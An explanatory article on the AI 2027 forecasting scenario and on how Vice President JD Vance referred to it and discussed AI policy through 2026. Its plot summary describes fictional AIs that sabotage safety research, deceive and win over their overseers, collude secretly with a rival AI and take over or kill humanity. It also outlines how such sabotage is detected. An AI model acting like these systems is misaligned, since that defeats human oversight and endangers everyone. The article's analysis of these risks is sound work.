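# How US political leaders have engaged with the AI 2027 scenario

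## What is AI 2027, and what part does it give the US government?

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story that forecasts the near future of artificial intelligence (AI). Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it online on 3 April 2025. In the story, an American company builds AI systems that take over the work of AI research, China steals one of them, and in October 2027 a joint committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. AI 2027 has two endings. In the race ending, the committee decides not to slow down, and by the middle of 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee slows development for a while and humans stay in control, though only a small group of them.

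Vice President JD Vance has read AI 2027, as Axios noted in *First look* (2026), an article on the authors' follow-up, AI 2040: Plan A. It is harder to establish who else in Washington has read it and whether it changed anyone's mind. The race with China and the fear of job losses were common topics there well before AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, so a politician can raise similar concerns without having read it. A direct reference is a statement that names the scenario or its authors, or identifies them beyond reasonable doubt.

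### The authors and their method

The AI Futures Project, the small research nonprofit that produced the scenario, gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published a shorter forecast in the same form, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He got many things wrong in it, but he correctly predicted sweeping US export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had promised a sequel, could not speculate freely in public while at OpenAI, and founded the nonprofit to write it after publicly breaking with the company in mid-2024.

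Three others wrote the content with him, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite the text so that people would want to read it.

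The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started over. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Those trends are less helpful after 2026 because AI in the story has begun to speed up its own development, and the group says their uncertainty grows from there. They also took comments from over 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises.

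The exercises matter most for the politics. Eight to fourteen people spend four hours playing out the arrival of very advanced AI, starting from April 2027 in the story. By then, a US company has an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen that AI's predecessor or something similar. Players have included congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In some runs, governments pay little attention and the leading company ends up with the power, while a few runs have ended in a world war. The AI Futures Project chose the starting date because it is the last point in the story that feels to its members anything like a robust prediction. Nearly all of the big government decisions in AI 2027 come after that date.

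The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is presented as a prediction. Its foreword says the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation", invites readers to argue back and offers prizes for rival scenarios. On the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained how literally to take the details. He said that he and his co-authors tried to describe what they thought most likely at a high level on misalignment and government involvement, then had to fill in particulars that they knew were each improbable. So the forecast includes Washington getting drawn in, but presumably not details such as a vote of exactly 6–4.

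### The story up to October 2027

Automated AI research drives the plot. AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which could speed up progress sharply. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI help. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September, when a year of algorithmic progress takes a week. Computing power, the other half of progress, still grows at its ordinary pace, so at a multiplier of 10 overall progress is only about five times faster than normal. The process leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at every intellectual task, and also faster and cheaper. In the race ending, superintelligence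 arrives in December 2027.

AI 2027 uses a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and gives it a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. At first the US government is little more than a customer. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts buying directly from OpenBrain, though its procurement rules slow the process. In February 2027 the company shows its newest system, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. Officials care most about its hacking skills, and AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities. Someone suggests nationalization, but the President's advisers from the tech industry reply that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract.

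They come too late, and China steals Agent-2. The White House then adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. The President authorizes cyberattacks against DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing power into a hardened zone. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

By May the President and his advisers have seen an early Agent-3. They agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match human experts across all mental work, is probably close, but disagree about what that means. They focus mostly on secrecy. New clearance rules force out some foreign staff and some people sympathetic to AI safety, who might become whistleblowers. In July the trailing American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain has the President's support.

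In August the White House realizes how fast AI is advancing. The President, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, worries that the AIs may be doing the same, and OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient. His administration tightens chip export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain employees. It prepares to take other companies' datacenters for OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese datacenters. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. Diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but officials generally prefer to widen the American lead, and China's overtures produce no agreement.

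The next system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. OpenBrain has a document of goals and rules that its systems are supposed to absorb. But training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions it cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest. AI 2027 describes the resulting system as one that wants to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and treats the rest as a hindrance. Agent-4 intends to make its successor loyal to itself.

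The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, as if they had been sabotaging it. Probes of its internal activity also turn up a lot of thinking about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, but DeepCent is two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. European leaders hold summits to demand a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House fears both OpenBrain's power and its AI. It considers replacing the chief executive, drops the idea after employees protest, and sets up the Oversight Committee, made up of government officials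 and company leaders. This committee decides what to do about Agent-4, and Congress has no vote. In the rest of the story, Congress's main act is to send payments to workers who have lost their jobs.

### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which works to win the committee's trust. In November 2027 the Chinese leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public favors talks. OpenBrain's leadership asks the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He nods, and AI 2027 describes no further deliberation on his part.

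Humans then lose control of Agent-5, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it. This happens without a coup. Senior members of Congress, Cabinet officials and generals get access to Agent-5, and most of those with access talk to it for hours a day because it is so useful. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. During 2028, Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrible new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. The two AIs broker a peace in 2029, under which both countries install a successor that the AIs designed together. The successor serves those two AIs, and in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons.

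In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead, because of public pressure and its own fears. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can read. It is also much weaker than Agent-4, speeding up research 20-fold rather than 70-fold, and OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent.

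In response, the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five biggest American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders agree to this, and OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. In February 2028, a later AI system called Safer-3 presents his options, including a compromise with China. He chooses the one with the slogan "We win, they lose".

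The Vice President plays a role only in this ending. He is running for president in 2028, and voters mostly want AI to stop. He therefore plays down the administration's record of pushing AI forward and campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence, although OpenBrain builds superintelligence in April, the month after his Super Tuesday primaries, and the President announces it in May. The Vice President is trailing badly in March, but by September, after a treaty with China, he is five points ahead. His opponent wants Congress to control the AIs, and he answers that Congress would be "much too slow". He wins the election easily.

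DeepCent's AI has secretly offered to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources of space. It and Safer-4, the American superintelligence, settle the treaty's real terms between themselves and produce a decoy version for Beijing. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House. Around 2030, a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years brings down the Chinese Communist Party, and countries join a world government under a United Nations label but obvious American control. AI 2027 leaves open whether the Oversight Committee ever gives up its power over the AIs.

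### A warning about racing, or a warning about China?

Readers can draw quite different lessons from this story. The Center for AI Safety observed in *AI Safety Newsletter 51* that its risk has both technical and political causes, and readers who already have a view on China will tend to weigh the political ones in line with that view.

The race ending is the obvious support for reading AI 2027 as a warning against racing. In that ending, the AI that causes the disaster is American, China is behind throughout, and the fear of losing the lead outweighs the evidence against Agent-4. The President also rejects a proposed treaty. In a note beside the point where the story splits, AI 2027 says that slowing down is the better choice.

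AI 2027 also offers plenty of support for the view that China is the danger. China has spies inside OpenBrain for years and steals Agent-2 weeks after OpenBrain begins training it in earnest. Chinese party leaders discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. The committee hears that a slowdown would give up America's lead, and this proves correct when it does slow down. In the slowdown ending, the United States is rescued by its advantage in chips, which the President enlarges by force of law, and "We win, they lose" more or less comes true. Someone who wants export controls, better security at AI companies and a short safety check on the way to victory can find all three in this ending, which is the one that goes well.

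In both endings, China does not pause and its own AI is misaligned. A politician could cite this to argue that China would never stop, and that a pause by America alone would hand it the lead. But in both endings the Chinese government also wants a mutual slowdown. In the race ending, the President refuses it. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider several kinds of agreement, and AI 2027 lists ways to check compliance: intelligence work, inspectors who confirm that chips are switched off, monitoring hardware on the chips themselves, and AI lie detection. This would be a verified slowdown, in which countries agree to develop AI more slowly and can check each other's compliance. It fails because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in and neither trusts the checks.

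In the slowdown ending, China's misaligned AI is also a product of the race. DeepCent suspects that its system has the same fault as Agent-4, but stopping to investigate would put it further behind, so it settles for a safety method that seems good enough. The anti-racing reading therefore better explains why things go wrong, but it is much less help on what to do instead, because nowhere in AI 2027 do two governments negotiate a pause that works. The only treaty that holds is one that superintelligences arranged. The AI Futures Project does not offer the slowdown ending as a plan either, and describes it as muddling through with luck, on optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is.

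### What the authors forecast in April 2025

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a given AI capability will arrive, usually stated as a probability by a date. Many readers have taken the title of AI 2027 for a timeline, but it was meant as a weaker claim. When the scenario was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were later.

The most likely year (statisticians call it the mode) is the year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 45% in 2030 or later, including never. The most likely year is 2027, since no other single year has as much as 20%. The cumulative probability is 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029. This forecaster can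 truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 70% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of it. The median is later because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but only slightly before it.

When AI 2027 was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the group began drafting the scenario in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, but the group did not change the scenario's timeline.

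In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. The median forecasts behind that date were again later. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that contributed to the research, listed them in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* as 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, a co-author of the supporting forecast, 2030 for Lifland, and 2033 for FutureSearch. The ranges in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* were wide, and even the narrowest, Jurkovic's, ran from 2026 to 2040.

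For these dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) assumed no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves. The dates therefore describe how fast AI might arrive if nobody in power intervenes. If Washington did intervene and AI arrived later, that would not show the forecast was wrong.

AI 2027 may not have made clear to readers in 2025 that its authors' median forecasts were later than the dates in the story. The original foreword called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, and the later medians were mentioned in a footnote. The AI Futures Project added a paragraph about them to the foreword only on 22 November 2025, so anyone in Washington who read the story in its first months had to look down the page for the qualification. The group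 has since revised its dates in both directions, and in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) it judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed that AI 2027 predicted.

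## What did Vice President Vance say about it?

In May 2025, Vance told Ross Douthat, a conservative *New York Times* columnist, that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat was interviewing him for *Interesting Times*, the *Times* podcast he hosts, in an episode titled *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). They spoke in Rome on 19 May, and the *Times* released the episode on 21 May, seven weeks after AI 2027 came out. They spent most of the hour on faith, immigration and trade, and got to AI only near the end.

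### Which paper he meant

Vance did not give the paper's title or author, but there is little doubt that he meant AI 2027. When Douthat first brought up AI, he said "the last guest on this podcast" had been prophesying imminent doom. That guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose interview the *Times* had published on 15 May, six days before Vance's. In it, Kokotajlo and Douthat went through AI 2027 step by step. Vance said he had not listened to that episode, and Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had the gist. Douthat's reply makes sense only if the paper was AI 2027, because Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, stops before most of the events he and Kokotajlo had discussed.

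The remark is a direct reference to AI 2027, but it gives little detail. Vance mentioned the paper without being asked, but did not say when he read it, whether he finished it or whether it convinced him. AI 2027 is a long web page with several technical forecasts attached, and he could have meant any part of it. Douthat did not ask for his opinion of it, either then or in June 2026, when Vance returned to the show for *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*.

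### What Kokotajlo had told Douthat

In Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), Kokotajlo began by cautioning that AI 2027 was one scenario and a best guess, and mentioned that his own estimate was now 2028. He then described the automation of AI research that drives the plot. He said that most jobs outside programming are safe at the beginning, and agreed when Douthat added, "For 18 months."

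Douthat himself doubted the speed. He argued that a superintelligence might design a robot plumber quickly, but someone would still have to find land, get permits and build the factories. He would bet on five to ten years before robot plumbers were common. Kokotajlo found that reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster because governments would remove obstacles. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose AIs tell him they can transform the economy in one year if he waives the rules, or in ten if he does not, while China pushes ahead.

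Vance said that if two countries had superintelligence, but one kept it locked up while the other used it in its factories and military, the second would dominate completely after a year or so. He said that country might even be able to shoot down the other's nuclear missiles. He added that such a race would be quite bad for humanity.

His other main worry was that nobody can reliably tell an AI that follows its instructions from one that is only pretending to. He compared it to a call center worker who seems to want to solve the customer's problem but may care more about whatever determines their pay. Douthat suggested that governments regulate only dangers they have already experienced, so anyone who wants limits on AI should perhaps hope for a smaller disaster first. Kokotajlo agreed that people learn from harsh experience, but he wouldn't say he hoped for a disaster, and said that by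 the time this problem has happened, it is too late.

They also discussed who would be in charge. Kokotajlo expected the executive branch to move faster than the rest of the government, which would result in something like an oligarchy. He wanted the AIs to be under democratic control, as the US Army is, with at least Congress able to see what they were doing.

### Jobs and the pace of change

Douthat asked Vance how likely he thought a profound economic revolution was while he and Trump were in office. He also asked how much Vance worried about the downsides, "not even on the apocalyptic scale" but on the cultural one, as people come to feel obsolete. Douthat had invited Vance to leave human extinction aside, so Vance's silence on it is weak evidence of what he thinks.

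Vance began with jobs, saying that new technology does disrupt them but more often makes workers more productive than it replaces them. He gave the example of bank tellers. In the 1970s, people predicted that hundreds of thousands of tellers would lose their jobs, but he said there are more tellers today than when the cash machine arrived, and they do different, more productive work for pretty good wages. Douthat commented that this was "a relatively slow pace of change" by the standards of current predictions, and Vance agreed, repeating the phrase.

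Vance did not expect mass unemployment among truck drivers. He thought they might work more efficient hours, get more sleep, and spend more time on the last mile of a delivery than staring at a highway for 13 hours a day. He called himself optimistic about the economic side but said he did not mean to understate people's concerns.

This contradicts AI 2027 on both jobs and speed. The teller example works because the cash machine took over one task and left the tellers with others. In the episode that Vance skipped, Kokotajlo had answered this kind of argument by saying that AGI could also do whatever new jobs people might move to, which he saw as the important difference from past automation. The two men would still disagree if every event in AI 2027 took place five years late, because AI would still replace most workers instead of making them more productive.

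In *AI #117*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the teller comparison a "zombie argument". He accepted that displaced workers find other work up to a point, but said this stops once AI can do the next job too. He also could not see how self-driving trucks would leave the number of drivers unchanged. He agreed with Vance on priorities, because a government can redistribute money and the other dangers are harder to fix.

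Vance may have rejected AI 2027's view of work, or he may never have connected the scenario with the labor market. Either way, reading it had not persuaded him of its central economic claim by May 2025.

### Chatbots, cybersecurity and the paper

Vance said he worried about "pretty much everything" that was not economic, and above all about how people relate to one another. Young men and women are not dating, he said, so they are not marrying or starting families. He thought dating apps were probably more destructive than people appreciate. He said AI could make things worse if millions of teenagers talk to chatbots that do not have their best interests at heart. Even a well-meaning chatbot could make human company less appealing to them, since other people have their own wants and needs, which Vance considered one of the great things about marriage. He had talked to the Pope about this the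 same day.

Loneliness is at most a side issue in AI 2027, where the attachment that matters is the one Washington officials form to Agent-5. The chatbot Vance describes, which tries to "hook" a teenager, resembles Kokotajlo's call center worker a little, since both appear to be helping while they pursue something else. But a chatbot that keeps teenagers talking may be doing what its maker designed it to do, in which case it is not misaligned.

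Vance then turned to defense and technology, where his remarks came closer to the scenario. "We could wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity," he said, and where bank accounts would no longer be safe. He also worried that AI could cause strange things to happen in space that would turn communications systems hostile or leave them useless. Officials in AI 2027 also worry about hacking well before they ask whether the AI itself can be trusted, a question Vance did not raise here.

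"So, yeah, I'm worried about this stuff," Vance concluded, and his next sentence was about the paper. That order suggests that he connected AI 2027 with his own worries and did not find it laughable. His worries did not necessarily come from AI 2027, because he had spent most of his time talking about teenagers and chatbots, a concern he could not have got from the paper in anything like that form.

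### Could the government pause?

Douthat's last question on AI was whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way. He set aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario", named after the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and brought up the arms race before Vance answered. Vance said he did not know. He said that if America paused, China might not, and Americans could then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

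AI 2027 gives Vance some grounds for wondering whether China would pause, since China does not pause in either ending. Kokotajlo's warning to Douthat about holding back alone gives him further grounds. But in the race ending, China also offers a treaty, which the American president turns down. Vance did not ask whether the United States could negotiate a joint pause, or how it might check that China was complying.

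The danger Vance described also differs from the one in AI 2027. He feared that China could use AI to enslave Americans, which would require China to control the AI. China never has that kind of control in AI 2027, because its own AI is misaligned too. Vance did not dispute Douthat's premise that AI might get out of control, but the fear he expressed in response was about who would control it.

His answer is hard to reconcile with his view of jobs, because an AI that changes the economy about as much as the cash machine did could not enslave a country. Perhaps he expects military uses to arrive much sooner than economic ones, which would fit what he said about cybersecurity, but he did not explain.

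Immediately after discussing the pause, he turned to the Pope. He said the American government is not equipped to provide "full-scale moral leadership" through the changes that AI will bring, but the Church is. He called this one of his prayers for Leo's papacy. Douthat had already pointed out that Leo chose his name with reference to Leo XIII, who developed a Catholic response to the industrial era. Catholic World Report's *In new interview, JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) quoted the remark about moral leadership but did not mention the paper.

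AI 2027 gives the Church no comparable role, and Kokotajlo proposed a political remedy in his interview. Vance was not proposing to hand AI policy to the Vatican, and moral leadership can coexist with regulation. But he had been asked what his own government could do in an emergency, and he named nothing it should do.

### Claims that go further than the interview

Other writers soon read more into his one sentence than he had said, though Axios kept to his words in reporting that he read AI 2027. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vance had name-checked the scenario, but Vance used no name. TechCentral.ie was more careful, reporting that Vance "appeared to reference" Kokotajlo's work when he discussed competition between the United States and China. It could have been more definite about which paper he meant, and it got the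 context slightly wrong, because Vance mentioned the paper at the end of his list of worries and China came up only in reply to the next question.

The interview does not support a bolder claim that also circulates online, that Vance referred to the scenario's warnings in conversations about international coordination on AI. He mentioned the paper in one conversation, with a journalist, and repeated none of its warnings. The closest he came to discussing international coordination was wondering whether China would pause too. He said he had discussed technology with one foreign head of state, the Pope, but that they talked about young people and dating.

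Some people who worry about AI also concluded more from the interview than it supports. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog was pleased that Vance had not glibly dismissed the paper, and concluded that minds were open at high levels of government. Vance did not dismiss the paper, but he did not assess it either. Mowshowitz called the news a surprise "in a good way" and took it as a reason to write essays, because powerful people may read them. His other example was *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the race to superintelligence that Ivanka Trump had read. The interview supports that lesson quite well, because it shows that a piece of writing can reach a vice president within weeks, but it does not show that the paper persuaded him.

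### Did AI 2027 fail with him?

Some critics think the thriller plot of AI 2027 drowned out its warning, because so much of it is about spies, a stolen model and a shrinking American lead. They argue that if the authors hoped to make people like Vance take a pause seriously, he was about the best reader they could have had, yet when Douthat asked him about a pause, he thought of China. They add that an official who sees a choice between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China, so a story built around that choice could turn officials against any regulation.

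Others call the same answer a success because American officials had treated China as the rival to beat in new technologies for more than a decade, and had usually responded by going faster. In their view, pausing alone has real drawbacks that a sensible person would raise, and it is remarkable that a sitting vice president did not reject the idea of pausing AI when asked about it. Mowshowitz went further and read the answer as an opening bid to pause if necessary, provided China did the same.

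The charge of failure assumes that Vance took his reason from AI 2027, but nothing he said suggests that he did. He did not connect China with the paper, and Douthat had just mentioned the arms race. The reason was also available to him before April 2025. In a Paris speech in February 2025, Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, and the Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025) already described China as a state-backed contender for global dominance. He also did not say that the United States should not pause. But the critics are right that he showed no sign of having absorbed the most important warning in AI 2027, that whoever wins the race may not control what they have built.

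Vance left the question open, as the more hopeful readers say. But Douthat raised it, and "I don't know" is an easy answer to give a friendly interviewer about a hypothetical. Because Douthat asked whether the government would be *capable* of pausing, someone firmly opposed to a pause could have given the same answer. Mowshowitz infers an opening bid from the one objection Vance raised. That objection would disappear if China agreed to pause, but Vance never said it was his only one.

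A modest version of the hopeful reading still describes his answer better. In May 2025, the vice president had read AI 2027, was worried about AI, and did not rule out a pause. It is unclear whether AI 2027 contributed to his worry or to his answer about a pause, because we don't know how he would have answered Douthat's question before reading it.

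## Did Vance's position on AI change afterwards?

Vance's views on regulation and China changed little between February 2025 and December 2026. He grew more worried about who would profit from AI, and in September 2026 he publicly opposed slowing it down.

### The speech in Paris

Vance gave his first major policy speech as vice president, which was about AI, at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. AI 2027 appeared seven weeks later, so the speech can't have drawn on it. In his *Remarks* (2025), he told the other leaders he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also compared AI to the steam engine, a large claim but a much smaller one than AI 2027 makes.

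He also said that AI "will never replace human beings" but would make workers more productive, and he expected them to get higher wages and better benefits in return. He thought AI leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point. More than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on responsible AI at the summit, but the United States did not, as Adamson and Madhani of the Associated Press reported.

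The table compares that speech with what he said after the Douthat interview of May 2025.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | After May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Too much could kill the industry, and big companies may want safety rules for their own benefit | July 2025: America is done with overregulating. September 2026: AI companies' requests for regulation are a "Trojan horse". December 2026: Congress should protect free speech from AI developers |
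| Jobs | AI will never replace people and should raise wages | July 2025: there are more bank tellers now than in the 1970s. December 2026: robots won't take every job but could create "wage slaves" |
| Loss of control | He had not come to talk about safety | May 2026: people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. September 2026: AI won't become Skynet. December 2026: who do the machines answer to? |
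| China | America will stop authoritarian regimes from stealing its AI | July 2025: stay ahead, but sell China less sensitive goods. July 2026: stay competitive while preventing social harm. December 2026: fear of foreign rivals is valid but should not crowd out other questions |

### Regulation

In July 2025, Vance discussed the Paris speech with the hosts of *All-In*, a technology podcast. One host, David Sacks, was by then the White House's AI czar. According to Speak's transcript, *Winning the AI Race*, Vance said that President Trump had really wanted him to go to Paris, and that they saw a chance to announce that America was done with overregulating and with "constant worrying about the future". He accused the Biden administration and Europe of "safetyism". He accepted that AI raised problems in areas such as consumer protection and data privacy, but thought a country too frightened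 of them would get the worst of the problems and none of the benefits.

Two months earlier, Vance had told Douthat that he was worried about AI. The two statements are compatible, because someone can worry about a technology and still oppose regulating it. But July 2025 would have been a natural time for Vance to show that AI 2027 had made him more willing to regulate, and he gave no sign of it.

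Vance was also suspicious of companies that asked for regulation. In Paris he said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often already ahead in the market, and that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. He was still making this argument 19 months later, when he called AI companies' efforts to seek regulation a "Trojan horse", as Sunil reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). His suspicion of market leaders predates AI 2027, and in the scenario the companies that ask for regulation are the ones trailing OpenBrain.

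By December 2026 Vance did want one kind of AI law. On 1 December, a month after the Republicans lost the midterm elections, he spoke at Samford, a Baptist-affiliated university in Alabama. He said that the people behind nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, were "extremely secular" and "extremely progressive", and that they would build their worldview into every answer unless the public could hold them to account. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes his example, that Anthropic's model Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. The outlets that repeated this story gave no further detail, according to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a digest of the news coverage.

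Vance asked Congress to protect free speech by law. Otherwise, he said, "the next Democratic president will preside over the worst censorship problem" in American history. In Paris he had already made fun of image generators that showed George Washington as black, and had warned that "massive players" might use AI to censor people or control their thoughts. The request for legislation was new, and his reason for it was partisan.

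### Jobs

The change in Vance's position is easier to see on jobs. In July 2025, he repeated the bank teller example he had given Douthat and added an argument from productivity. If robots were about to take everyone's jobs, he said, output per worker would be soaring, because fewer people would be producing the same goods. It was flat, so he concluded that America was using too little technology. He called automation his favorite answer to farmers who say they need immigrant labor.

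The productivity argument rebuts the claim that robots have already taken most jobs. It is a weak argument against AI 2027, in which the big job losses come after AI has learned to do research, which it had not done by July 2025. Vance said he was worried about one kind of displacement, but it had more to do with immigration than with AI. He objected to technology companies that laid off thousands of Americans and then applied for visas to hire foreigners.

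Seventeen months later at Samford, Vance was less confident than he had been in Paris that workers would share in the gains. He still expected superintelligence to create great prosperity, but said it could also produce extreme wealth inequality. Robots wouldn't steal all the jobs, he said, but they could "turn us into wage slaves in our own country". A Russian-language report, RIA Novosti's *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026), adds that he thought the outcome would depend on whose interests the government's rules served.

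This did not bring him much closer to AI 2027, whose central economic claim is that AI will be able to do nearly all jobs. Vance was describing a world of wage slaves, in which most people still work and a few get rich from it. That is a familiar populist complaint and doesn't require superintelligence.

The rest of the speech suggests that the change came from a broader message about people who feel left behind, with AI as one example. Vance told Republicans that they could no longer ignore wealth inequality. He said that about half of 30-year-olds were married homeowners in the 1960s, compared with 12% today, and he proposed a cap on credit card interest rates and a tax credit for family caregivers. PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) described Vance's political future as in jeopardy after the party's defeat. The Wall Street Journal's *Vance Embraces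 Economic Populism as Solution to GOP's Political Woes* (2026) discussed his new emphasis on healthcare and inequality alongside a possible 2028 presidential run.

Vance also had no clear plan to address his worry about workers. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), published on 21 June, said it was unclear how his thinking might translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told the magazine this was unsurprising because no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labor force.

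### Loss of control

Vance's clearest statements about keeping people in charge of machines came after the Pope had written on the subject. On 25 May 2026, the Vatican presented Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is about human dignity in the age of AI. Vance told NBC News that he had read "bits and pieces" of it and some of the press coverage, and that what he had read of it "sounds very profound" (Scanlon, *Vance says Pope Leo's new encyclical 'sounds very profound'*, 2026). He was glad that the Pope was rethinking Catholic social teaching for a changed world, and agreed that new weapons required updating just war theory, the Church's doctrine on when a war is morally justified. A week earlier, before the encyclical came out, he had said that he would probably agree with some of it and might not agree with the rest.

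On 28 May, Vance spoke to graduating officers at the US Air Force Academy. According to Cella (2026), in *Vance Echoes Pope Leo's Message on AI in AF Commencement Address*, he endorsed the Pope's advice not to outsource the most important moral decisions to digital technology, and told the officers to use technology to improve themselves "but never submit to it". He also said that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions.

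That is closer to AI 2027 than anything he said in Paris, because officials who refused to let a machine decide for them would be harder for Agent-5 to win over. But Vance was talking about an officer's duty when using a weapon, and requiring humans to decide offers little protection if an AI controls what they know. Vance said he got the idea from the Pope.

In September 2026, Vance dismissed the fear that AI could become a force like Skynet that takes over nuclear weapons and unleashes killer robots. He also warned in those remarks that the most powerful models already pose serious cybersecurity risks, as IANS reported in *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). In May 2025 he had said only that the world could soon wake up without cybersecurity. More capable models are a simpler explanation for the new wording than the AI 2027 scenario, which he had read over a year earlier.

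Vance could reject the Skynet scenario without rejecting AI 2027, in which the AIs take over mostly by persuasion. But it would be odd for someone who found the race ending plausible to reassure the public about killer robots and say nothing more.

Earlier that month Vance had also rejected calls to slow AI development, and said that Americans "should not be scared". This does not quite contradict what he told Douthat, because he could oppose a slowdown now while keeping a pause as an option for an emergency. But his opposition to a slowdown sixteen months after the May answer counts against Mowshowitz's reading of that answer as an opening bid for a joint pause.

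At Samford, Vance said that the question people should ask about AI is "Not what these machines can do, but who do they answer to?" He also said that humans should control robots and not the reverse. He went straight on to the control of information, and accused the developers. He assumed that the machines do answer to someone, and objected to who it was. Without that context, his first two remarks could pass for a summary of AI 2027. His fear of concentrated power also appears in the scenario, especially in the slowdown ending, and he had expressed a version of it in Paris.

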